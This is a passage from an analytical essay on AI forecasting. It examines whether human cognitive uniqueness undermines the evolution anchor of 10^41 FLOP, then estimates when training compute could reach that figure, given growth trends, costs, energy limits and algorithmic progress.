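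The strength of the objection depends on what the rare thing might be. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, write that this uniqueness "remains poorly understood". Some researchers attribute it to a new mechanism in the human brain. Others think an ape's brain with more capacity, or with access to accumulated knowledge, would be enough.

### Reasoning about relations

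Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind, not only in degree as Darwin held. Many animals can perceive a relation, such as that two objects look alike, but on this view only people can reason about relations between relations. A preschool child, for example, understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike.

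Psychologists test animals for this ability by showing them a sample and rewarding them for choosing a display whose items are related in the same way. If the sample is AA, the correct choice is BB rather than CD. If the sample is EF, the correct choice is GH rather than JJ. Apes, baboons and even pigeons have passed versions of this test. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass by estimating how much variety each display contains, without any concept of sameness.

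In one experiment, researchers trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task and could apply it to new icons. The researchers then reduced the sample display to two icons, which made little difference to the people. The baboons still did well when the two icons matched, but their performance fell to chance when the icons differed.

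Entropy, a measure of variety in bits, can explain this pattern. Identical icons have an entropy of zero, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits (log₂ 16), while two different icons have only 1 bit (log₂ 2). A baboon that has learned to tell a lot of variety from none may therefore confuse a little variety with none, whereas a person who thinks "these are different" does not.

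However, two baboons are a small sample. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, replied that Penn and colleagues may have dismissed animals' abilities too quickly, and that nobody yet knew what relational thought in children develops from. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, review evidence that crows and monkeys can solve simple problems of this kind. Chimpanzees solve them more easily after learning tokens that stand for "same" and "different". Animals therefore probably have some relational reasoning, although none comes close to humans.

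Engineers could still build human reasoning even if it differs in kind from that of other animals. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, so they look for how the human ability could have evolved from an older brain. They suggest that computer models combining neural networks with symbols show one way this could work. If they are right, people could describe the mechanism and build it on purpose, even though blind search might rarely find it.

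### A single operation behind syntax

*How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) proposes an even simpler difference. It attributes human syntax to an operation called Merge, which takes two elements and forms a set. From "the" and "apples" it makes {the, apples}. Merge can also operate on its own output, making {ate, {the, apples}} and so on without limit. It can also reuse an element from inside a set. In "guess what boys eat", "what" comes at the front of its clause but is also the thing eaten, which corresponds to {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}.

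Bolhuis and colleagues see no evidence of this kind of syntax in any other species, including songbirds, which learn complex songs by imitation. They also think it appeared suddenly. Anatomically modern humans date from about 200,000 years ago, but the earliest clearly symbolic objects, pierced shell beads, are only about 100,000 years old. According to *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Berwick and Chomsky argue that such a simple operation had to come from a single mutation.

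De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested whether the short time available favours a single mutation. Most new mutations disappear by chance, even helpful ones. In a population of several thousand, a mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s spreads to everyone with a probability of about

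1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring (s = 1) has a 49% chance of spreading once it has occurred, and one that adds 1% has about a 1% chance. The first is therefore about fifty times as likely to spread. But if mutations with the smaller effect occur more than fifty times as often, more of them will spread. De Boer and colleagues conclude that the most likely history is a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

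Their result makes a gradual origin more plausible but doesn't show that half-developed syntax was useful. The Avida experiments illustrate why this matters, since digital organisms evolved the hardest logic function only when simpler ones also earned rewards. In *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, Lieberman (2015) argues that language evolved over millions of years from older abilities, mainly for communication. If so, a slightly better way to combine words could have helped its users long before anyone spoke in full sentences.

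Merge is no obstacle for engineers, because a programmer can write an operation that forms sets from its own output in a few lines. The theory also requires concepts for words to stand for, a link from syntax to thought, and a link to speech or signs. Bolhuis and colleagues call it speculative whether any of the concepts existed before Merge. If language took extraordinary luck, it would be more worrying if the luck was needed to produce those concepts than if it was needed to produce Merge.

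### Knowledge that accumulates

Other researchers think much of the difference lies outside the individual brain. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, whom Penn and colleagues quote, imagine a child who grows up alone on a desert island. They expect that the child's cognitive skills in adulthood "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes. They think humans are unique in their ability to take part in activities with shared goals and intentions, through which children learn other people's skills.

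In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich similarly attributes human brilliance to the sharing of information in communities and across generations. Henrich and Muthukrishna's *What Makes Us Smart* (2023) discusses the resulting "collective brain", which includes institutions such as science and law because they help groups make better decisions.

Culture could begin to accumulate after a small change in the learner. Suppose making a good spear takes ten steps and each expert teaches two pupils. If pupils copy each step correctly 90% of the time, the chance that a pupil gets all ten right is 0.9^10, or 35%. Each expert then leaves only 0.7 new experts on average, and the technique dies out. At 99% accuracy, each expert leaves 1.8 new ones and the technique spreads. The technique begins to spread when accuracy passes about 93%, although nothing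 new happens in any single brain at that point.

Archaeology suggests that human culture can change a great deal without a change in the brain. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. It estimates that producing them took about as much information capacity as the earliest precursor of cuneiform writing. That precursor appeared more than 30,000 years later, so people apparently had the capacity for such a system long before their descendants developed writing.

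But culture can't be the whole explanation, because other apes don't acquire it even when people offer it to them. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project that gave a child and a bonobo similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of language. The bonobo's stayed at about 1.15, although he understood much longer sentences than he produced. Penn and colleagues likewise argue that the gap is too deep for language or culture alone to explain.

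If cumulative culture is essential, a search that tests each system alone could stall at the level of an ape, however much computation it uses. Engineers would need to train groups of systems that can teach one another, or give systems an existing culture. Reproducing human culture from scratch would add little to the anchor. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived, and even if each brain performed 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of what evolution used.

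### A larger primate brain

The account most favourable to rediscovery is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, as the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes it. On this account, only its total number of neurons, 86 billion, is remarkable. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that its mass and the proportion of its neurons in the cortex are what one would expect of a primate with that many neurons. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* points out that other primates even have counterparts of the brain areas that people use for language.

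Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that this quantitative difference is enough. In their view, people can store more information and pass it between mental processes faster than other primates, which improves every kind of thinking. They criticise what they call "silver bullet" theories, such as those based on syntax or relational reasoning, for explaining only one human talent. A special ability for grammar, for example, would not explain why people also excel at making tools.

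People even have an advantage in very simple tasks. In one, an animal sees three objects and finds food under the one that differs from the other two. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took an average of 203, and six-year-olds took 96. Evolution probably did not prepare children specifically for this task.

A little more capacity can also make a new kind of learning possible. The pattern in ABAB appears only after four items, so an animal that can hold only three in mind cannot discover it. Similarly, a program that reads a string such as aaabbb once, to check that it has as many b's as a's, must remember how many a's it has seen. With only four memory states, it cannot distinguish all five counts from zero to four, so it will accept some wrong strings or reject some right ones. More memory lets the same method handle longer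 strings.

These comparisons don't isolate capacity as well as the theory requires. Children can use language to remember a rule, and adults have often taught them similar games. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that information capacity is difficult to measure directly. If researchers infer that people have more capacity from their better performance on tasks, they can't also use capacity as an independent explanation of that performance. Neuron counts are a more independent measure, but they don't show how much of the difference in thinking comes from the number of neurons.

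| Account | What a search would need to produce | What could still make that hard |
|---|---|---|
| Penn and colleagues | A way to represent relations that allows comparison between them | Partial versions might bring no benefit, so selection could not build the ability gradually. |
| Bolhuis and colleagues | Merge, together with concepts and links to thought and speech | The concepts or links might have taken luck. |
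| Henrich and Muthukrishna | Good learners in a group that preserves what they discover | A search that tests systems separately might never reward learning from others. |
| Cantlon and Piantadosi | More capacity in a brain like an ape's | The ape's brain might already have depended on luck. |

The accounts are compatible. Gentner and Christie (2008), in a reply to Penn and colleagues, argue that an inborn capacity for relations and a language that can express them reinforce each other. Analogies help children learn words, which in turn help them notice further analogies. A small difference at birth could then grow into a large one by adulthood, making human cognition look more like a separate invention than it was.

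### What a single success can show

According to the uniqueness objection, the fact that human thought evolved only once shows that it is hard to find. But a trait can be unique for other reasons. Elephants are the only living animals with their kind of trunk, yet nobody infers that engineers will struggle to build a flexible arm. If a trait is described in enough detail, few species will have it, and "language, science and cumulative culture" is a narrower description than "intelligence". Mills and colleagues cite research that raises doubts about how unusual even intelligence is.

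Some things are hard for natural selection but not for people. Shulman gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, none of which evolved in any animal. People achieved them with theory and planning, which let them reach designs that no series of small, useful changes leads to. The evolution anchor gives no upper bound for such achievements, but they show that engineers can sometimes succeed where natural selection did not.

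If other clever lineages had a fair chance to reach human-level thought and failed, that is some evidence that it is hard to evolve. Suppose there were nine such lineages, each with the same independent chance p of succeeding by now. The chance that all nine fail is (1 − p)^9.

| Chance of success for each lineage | Chance that all nine others fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 91% |
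| One in a million | More than 99.99% |

Nine failures are strong evidence against a 50% chance of success per trial, but they favour a one-in-a-million chance over a 10% chance by only about 2.6 to 1. They suggest that human-level thought is not very easy to evolve, but they hardly help to distinguish a moderately difficult step from one that a search of 10^41 FLOP would fail to find.

Even this evidence disappears if the first species to evolve human-level intelligence prevents others from evolving it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions, including, by their count, the loss of all other hominids, and now occupy the niche of the dominant tool user. If the first intelligent species usually does this, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planet, even where intelligence evolves fairly easily.

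For example, suppose ten lineages could each make the transition, and each would take 100 million years on average. The first success would come after about 10 million years on average, and the next about 11 million years after that. In that time, the first species could easily spread around the planet and change the conditions for the other lineages. It might conclude that its intelligence was a unique accident, even though nine other lineages could have made the same transition.

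Pre-emption requires a species that can alter its surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom note that it might not happen if most intelligent animals could not handle objects well enough to make technology. Whales and dolphins might be like this, but octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools. Pre-emption also gives no reason to think that intelligence evolves easily, because we would expect to have no equals whether it evolves easily or with difficulty.

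Human-level thought may also be rare because its benefits seldom justify the energy it requires. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and an animal has to find the extra food to fuel such a brain before it can benefit from planning or conversation. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that limited energy stops other primates from evolving more neurons than great apes have, and that our ancestors somehow escaped this limit. If so, many lineages may have had a workable way to evolve larger brains but not enough food to support them.

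This explanation would answer much of the objection, because engineers can reward intelligence directly and supply a system with electricity. It also fits well with the view that human abilities mostly extend those of other animals. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* points out that elephants, whales and certain birds evolved ape-like abilities with very different brains, and concludes that human intelligence combines and enhances abilities found in other vertebrates. The objection remains strong only if human-level thought is rare because few designs for it work.

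### The computation since the split from chimpanzees

Our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, which is roughly 2 × 10^14 seconds. Suppose it had a million members at a time, each with a brain that performed 10^15 FLOP/s. The total is then

10^6 individuals × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2 × 10^14 seconds = 2 × 10^35 FLOP

This total is two millionths of the evolution anchor. It is probably somewhat high for the assumed population, since our early ancestors had brains about a third as large as ours. Even with ten million individuals, the total would be only 2 × 10^36 FLOP. Almost all of the anchor's computation therefore occurred before, or outside, the evolution of humans from apes.

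The change to the genome may have been small too. Under Worden's limit, selection could have added at most about 30 kilobytes to the design of the whole body in that time, although MacKay's model allows far more.

A search that has produced something like a chimpanzee might need more than another 2 × 10^35 FLOP to produce something like a person, because we observe only the attempt that succeeded. If the human step was luck, the estimate should include the computation used in every attempt, including the failures.

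Suppose that a hundred lineages reached roughly an ape's level of intelligence and stayed there for 30 million years each. That would be 3 billion years of attempts for one success, 500 times the 6 million years our lineage took. If each lineage performed as much computation per year as ours, a success would take 10^38 FLOP on average, only a thousandth of the anchor. But Earth's history would look the same if such attempts succeeded on only one planet in a million, and the average would then rise to 10^44 FLOP.

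More than one hard step in the last 6 million years is very unlikely, so syntax, relational reasoning and the ability to understand other minds probably didn't each require a separate stroke of extraordinary luck. At most one of them probably did, and the others either evolved in the ordinary way or followed from that one. A sceptic can still argue that this one step was extremely hard, because the timing doesn't limit how hard a single step could be.

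The figure of 2 × 10^35 FLOP also excludes the computation needed to evolve the ape. Someone who thinks that chimpanzees were a few easy changes away from human intelligence may still believe that evolution was unlikely to find the structure of the primate brain. For this person, the objection still applies, but to an earlier period.

### What language models inherited

Language models learned from text to write grammatical sentences and solve many reasoning problems, although nobody built in Merge or a special module for comparing relations. This could count as rediscovery, because training produced mechanisms that do some of what human thought does, or as inheritance, because human brains produced the text.

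In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) asks whether the gap between people and animals comes from external symbol systems, such as language. If much of it does, the distinction between rediscovery and inheritance is less sharp. A child inherits words for abstract relations, along with methods such as counting and written arithmetic, and learns to think with them. A language model trained on books would receive many of the same tools.

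The amount of text a model needs helps show how much its training has to rediscover. Large models are trained on trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million by the age of thirteen. With so much more text, a model could rely on memorised phrases where a child has to learn a rule. Researchers in the BabyLM Challenge therefore train small models on no more than 100 million words.

One test presents pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". To recognise the first as correct, a model has to connect the verb with "keys" instead of the nearer "cabinet". On a large collection of such pairs, the best small models choose correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a general learning method can learn much of a language's syntax from about as many words as a child hears.

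This weakens the claim that a learner needs an inborn operation for syntax, but it does not refute the theory that people have one. The models often train on the same text many times, and they may score well without using the same rules as people. Chomsky has also objected that language models can learn languages no human could, so studying them reveals little about the human capacity for language. That may be a good objection to treating a model as a theory of the mind, but it does not matter to an engineer who wants a system that understands English.

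A harder test of rediscovery is to remove human data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games, and became stronger than the best existing programs. Training produced strategies that people had developed over centuries, as well as new ones. But people supplied the learning algorithm, and the rules of a game provide a perfect simulation and an unambiguous score, both of which science lacks.

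Language bears more directly on the objection. Artificial agents allowed to invent signals for solving shared tasks do develop simple codes, but these are far from a language in which speakers can explain a theory or teach a craft. The success of language models doesn't show that artificial agents could invent such a language, because the models were trained on human language that already existed.

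Cantlon and Piantadosi see a parallel between machine learning and their account of human evolution. In speech recognition, chess and computer vision, experts tried to build in specialised knowledge, but simpler methods with more computing power and general capacity eventually did better. Neural networks have also gained some abilities abruptly as they grew, much as a larger memory makes ABAB learnable. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that researchers dispute how far capacity explains these gains and whether the resulting systems reason as people do.

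The parallel is weaker than it looks because the larger networks usually also learned from more human data. A crow with ten times as many neurons would still have no written crow knowledge to learn from. Scaling may work so well in language models partly because people have already recorded their knowledge in a form that a network can learn from. The models' success shows that general learning combined with human text can produce much of what people do, but it doesn't show how far general learning would get without that text.

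AlphaEvolve's new mathematical results count against the strict sceptical view that AI systems trained on human writing can only recombine it. They show that inherited knowledge can be enough to find something new when people have chosen the problem and a computer can check the answer. They are weaker evidence about fields where most of the work is deciding what to try or what counts as success.

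An AI system might still become transformative by inheriting human knowledge rather than rediscovering it. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effects, and her bound assumes that researchers have as much training data as they want, so it does not require a system to reinvent language. The engineers of the Industrial Revolution changed the world by building on language, arithmetic and other knowledge they had inherited, and an AI system could do the same.

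The uniqueness objection does less to undermine the upper bound if engineers can use human data. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a search from scratch would stall below human-level thought and, if it did, a 75% chance that human data would get engineers past the obstacle. That leaves a 5% chance that they would remain stuck. Both estimates are guesses, and the 75% should be lower for anyone who thinks that people's ability to extend their culture depends on something their writing does not convey.

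## From a quantity of computation to a date

To find when training runs might reach 10^41 FLOP, suppose the largest one so far used C FLOP and the amount grows by a factor of g each year. A run of B FLOP is then

log₁₀(B/C) ÷ log₁₀(g)

years away. This is the number of orders of magnitude that remain, divided by the number gained each year.

### The date at current growth rates

The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often keep the number secret, so there may have been larger runs since, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). If this starting point were wrong by a factor of ten, the dates below would move by only one to three years.

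Evolution's total computation is 14.3 orders of magnitude above Grok 4's. Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten splits the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute into a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute and a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms, which make each operation more useful.

Other measures of physical growth give different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

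| What grows | Growth per year | Years to gain 14.3 orders of magnitude | Date, counting from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times | 36 | 2061 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3 times | 28 | 2053 |
| Physical training compute, in Alexander's review | 3.6 times | 26 | 2051 |
| Physical training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 20 | 2046 |
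| Effective training compute | 10.7 times | 14 | 2039 |

The date of 2039 assumes that 10^41 FLOP would be enough with the algorithms of 2025. Cotra's claim was about the algorithms of 2020, which makes the date 2037 instead. If algorithms become 3.0 times more efficient each year, one operation in 2025 achieves as much as 243 did in 2020, so Grok 4's training counts as about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms.

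### Why the growth cannot continue

Money will probably run out before any of the dates in the table. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, and its trend page shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a single run would cost as much as the world's annual output, about $110 trillion, by around 2035, and the table's dates are all later.

Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and says growth may slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't use more chips to compensate. A company that trained one model for several years would risk finishing with an outdated one.

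Leading developers can also increase their share of the world's AI compute, but once they use most of it, their compute can't grow faster than the world's total. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Training compute also doesn't increase with every new model. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

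Suppose physical training compute grows fivefold each year until 2030. After that, suppose budgets grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, while chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, as it has since 2023. Training compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and the largest training run would reach 10^41 FLOP around 2090.

Even this requires chips to keep improving without limit. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, puts the limit of current chip technology at about 10^24 FLOP per dollar, give or take two orders of magnitude. Grok 4's training got about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If FLOP per dollar grew 49% a year, chips would reach the limit around 2060. The largest run in this scenario would then use about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, still more than five orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

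### How much energy a rerun would take

The energy required is another check on whether a run of 10^41 physical operations is realistic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as a typical efficiency for AI hardware in 2026, after allowing for cooling, moving data and idle chips. Grok 4's training supports this figure, since it took 310 gigawatt-hours (1.1 × 10^15 joules), or about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.

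At Sharma's efficiency, the evolution anchor requires

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 10^29 joules

The world uses about 6.2 × 10^20 joules of energy a year, so this is 160 million years' worth. Cotra estimates that the neural activity of evolution took place over 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years. If people put the world's entire energy supply into today's chips, they could replay that activity only about twice as fast as it happened.

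Sharma also calculates how much computation would be possible with far larger energy supplies, using the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they control.

| Energy supply | Power in watts | FLOP/s at 10^12 FLOP per joule | Time to perform 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world today | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 | 160 million years |
| A planetary civilisation | 10^16 | 10^28 | 320,000 years |
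| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^38 | 4 minutes |

More efficient chips would help, but not enough. GATE's estimate for the best possible chips of the current type is about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, five thousand times Sharma's figure. At that efficiency, the run would still need as much energy as the world now uses in 32,000 years.

Computers also produce heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. If computing can use at most 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates, as *GATE* assumes by default, even the best chips could perform only 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. A run of 10^41 FLOP would then occupy every computer on the planet for 500 years. At the most optimistic end of GATE's range, where computing uses all of that energy and chips are twenty times more efficient than that, the run would take about ten weeks.

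No one could forecast a date for a literal rerun of evolution from present trends. The table's date of 2051 comes from extending a growth rate far past the point where money and energy would stop it. Karnofsky's prediction that such a run will probably become affordable this century therefore depends on algorithms becoming much more efficient.

### Whether algorithmic progress applies to this anchor

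A bound measured in effective compute is physically much easier to reach. If algorithms became 10^10 times more efficient, a run of 10^41 effective FLOP would need only 10^31 physical operations. At today's hardware efficiency, that would take 10^19 joules, or less than 2% of the energy the world uses in a year. If algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, this improvement would take about 21 years.

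Nobody knows whether so large an improvement is possible. GATE's default limit on further gains after 2025 is a factor of 10^4 in its table of parameters and 10^5 in the accompanying text, with a range from 50 to 10^8. The text calls the number highly speculative. One argument for 10^4 is that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, so another four seem more likely than not. With a gain of 10^4, the run would still need 10^37 physical operations. These would use 16,000 years of the world's energy with today's chips, or about three years' worth with the best possible ones.

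The measured rate of algorithmic progress may also be irrelevant. Researchers measure it by comparing how much computation older and newer neural networks need to reach the same score. A better design for an image classifier does not reduce the number of operations needed to simulate a worm. Gains in a literal rerun of evolution would have to come from simpler neuron models or better evolutionary search, and nobody has a growth rate for those.

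Cotra's bound allows any method, so better neural networks can count towards it. But the year to start counting from is partly arbitrary. *Open Thread 422* quotes an objection by David Schneider-Joseph to her estimate that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that most of them had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

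The objection applies even more clearly to the evolution anchor, because nothing in a count of worms and synapses is specific to 2020. The same count would give 10^41 FLOP in 2000, 2020 or 2040, and the reductions for progress would start from that figure each time. Starting in 2000, twenty years of progress at 3.0 times a year would have reduced it to 3 × 10^31 by 2020.

These forecasters would be making different claims about algorithms. One who starts from 2000 claims that the learning algorithms of that year could have produced transformative AI with as much computation as evolution used. That is harder to believe than the same claim about 2020, when researchers had networks that kept improving as they grew. Starting later makes the bound safer but gives a later date, though the difference between starting in 2020 and in 2025 is only about two years. A forecaster who doubts, as Cotra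 did, that progress on current tasks carries over to transformative AI should discount the anchor by a factor of less than 3.0 a year.

### How a distant ceiling affects the next few years

Even if nobody ever performs 10^41 FLOP, the ceiling affects how much probability a forecaster gives to the next few years. A forecaster who knows only that the requirement lies between Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 10^41 FLOP, counted in the effective compute of 2025, could spread probability evenly over the 14.3 orders of magnitude in that range, giving each 7%. Five years of growth at 10.7 times a year would cover 5.1 of them, so the probability of reaching the requirement in that time would be 36%. If the ceiling were 10^60 FLOP, the range would span 33.3 orders of magnitude, and the same five years would get only 15%.

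In an online debate about Cotra's report, a critic asked what would change if brute-force evolution took 10^60 operations instead of 10^43. A defender of the report replied that moving the ceiling from 20 to 40 orders of magnitude away would halve the probability of a typical order of magnitude. The defender also noted that estimates based on machine learning already span much of the range up to 10^40. A far higher ceiling would make it more plausible that those estimates are too low.

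The critic thought this was an illegitimate way to reason about algorithms, because a ceiling derived from one method need not apply to another. Neural networks might stop improving at some size and never reach human level. The defender answered that the same rule works for any number when only its range is known. If 10^43 operations are enough for a task and 10^23 are not, a reasonable first guess is a 50% chance that 10^33 are enough, and further evidence should change that guess.

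The bound limits the computation needed by the best method people can find, so the possibility that neural networks will stall does not remove it. But the critic was right that the bound does not justify spreading probability evenly across the range. It sets only the upper end, and the forecaster has to decide how to distribute the probability below it. The reasons for expecting gradient learning to be more efficient than natural selection favour putting less probability near the top. Cotra's weights did this by giving only 10% to the evolution anchor.

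GATE uses the anchor in a similar way. Users can set the effective compute needed to automate every task in the economy from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, a range taken from Cotra's report. The default is about 3 × 10^36. GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025, whereas Cotra used those of 2020, and GATE mentions no adjustment for the five years between. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3.0 each year, Cotra's upper limit of 10^41 FLOP would be about 4 × 10^38 in GATE's units.

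In GATE, the share of automated tasks starts to rise well before training runs are large enough to automate everything, so a high requirement for full automation need not mean a long wait for any economic effect. With the upper limit of 10^41 FLOP and the default settings, the share starts to rise at about 4 × 10^32 FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude less than that limit. An AI system that automated half the economy might already be transformative by Cotra's definition.

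### Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors

Yudkowsky rejected dating AI from any biological quantity. In his view, a forecaster who does not understand how to build a mind cannot learn when people will build one by measuring how much of some resource nature used. For example, a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted AI by asking when computers would be able to draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. The same may be true of operations.

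Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aircraft, which people could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. Extrapolating engine power alone would have missed whatever else the builders had to learn. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, Yudkowsky argued, many talented people would look for better ones and probably find them before then. He therefore expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra forecast, whether through existing methods or new ones.

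Yudkowsky's argument is a strong objection to using 10^41 FLOP as an estimate of what AI will require, but a weaker one to using it as a ceiling, which already allows for methods that need less compute. The comparison with the brain's 20 watts also leaves out the search that produced the brain, and the evolution anchor tries to include that search. But the argument still limits the ceiling's usefulness. If a new method might succeed at any level of compute, knowing that 10^41 FLOP is probably enough provides little information about when one will succeed.

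### How the 2020 forecast fared

Alexander judges that Cotra's forecast was right about most of its assumptions but about twenty years too late. AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 1.3 times a year when it was about 3.0 times. That difference compounds to a factor of 65 after five years and nearly 20 million after twenty.

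Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained networks released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise for it directly and it might require advances in several areas, such as vision and language, at once. Her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 accounts for about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from the data. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.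 Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on.

In 2023, Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from the early 2050s to 2043. In 2025, John Croxton compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch's data and reran the model with corrected growth rates, which gave a date of 2030. This date matches current opinion, which Alexander finds impressive. The match is weak evidence that the model's compute requirements are correct, because current opinion is also a forecast, and neither can be checked until transformative AI arrives.

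Alexander also thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The most plausible one, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours or days, lies near the middle, and using it alone barely changes the result. A critic replied that a method isn't reliable just because its extreme estimates happen to cancel. They singled out the evolution anchor because the thoughts of individual worms seem to have no bearing on how humans evolved.

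The critic argued that rough estimates usually work because their errors partly cancel. If each of five inputs is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the typical error in their product is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, instead of 32. Cancellation doesn't help when one input has no connection to the answer. This criticism of counting the worms is stronger if one treats 10^41 FLOP as a plausible requirement, as Cotra did when she gave it 10% weight. If the figure is a ceiling, including unnecessary computation only raises it.

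Some people who replied to Alexander also disputed his claim that no paradigm shift had occurred. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, so a model can do better by using more computation per answer. One critic thought this explained much of the recent progress and was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, since Cotra's model counts only training compute. Alexander considers the change too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. A commenter who agreed with him pointed out that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

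No training run has come close to 10^41 FLOP, so the forecast's record provides little evidence about whether that much is enough. The record does show how sensitive the date is to the growth rate. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026. Hobbhahn warned in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price of compute and for algorithmic progress rather than ranges. His warning applies equally to the evolution anchor's dates of 2037 and 2039.

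### Current forecasts

In February 2026, Alexander wrote that forecasts usually range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040. Progress has stayed fast since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

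Most of this range falls before or close to when effective compute would reach the evolution anchor. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the largest training run will have used about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, measured in 2025 effective compute, which is nearly ten orders of magnitude below the anchor. People who expect it that soon have more specific reasons, such as the abilities of existing models, and would hardly change their forecasts if the estimate of the anchor changed.

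Some sceptics give much lower probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate a 0.4% chance that AI that performs nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will be in large-scale use by 2043. They multiply the probabilities of ten conditions, including suitable algorithms, cheap robots, enough chips and power, and no delay from regulation or war. They acknowledge that multiplying so many probabilities easily produces a low number. Even if each condition had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the result would be only 11%.

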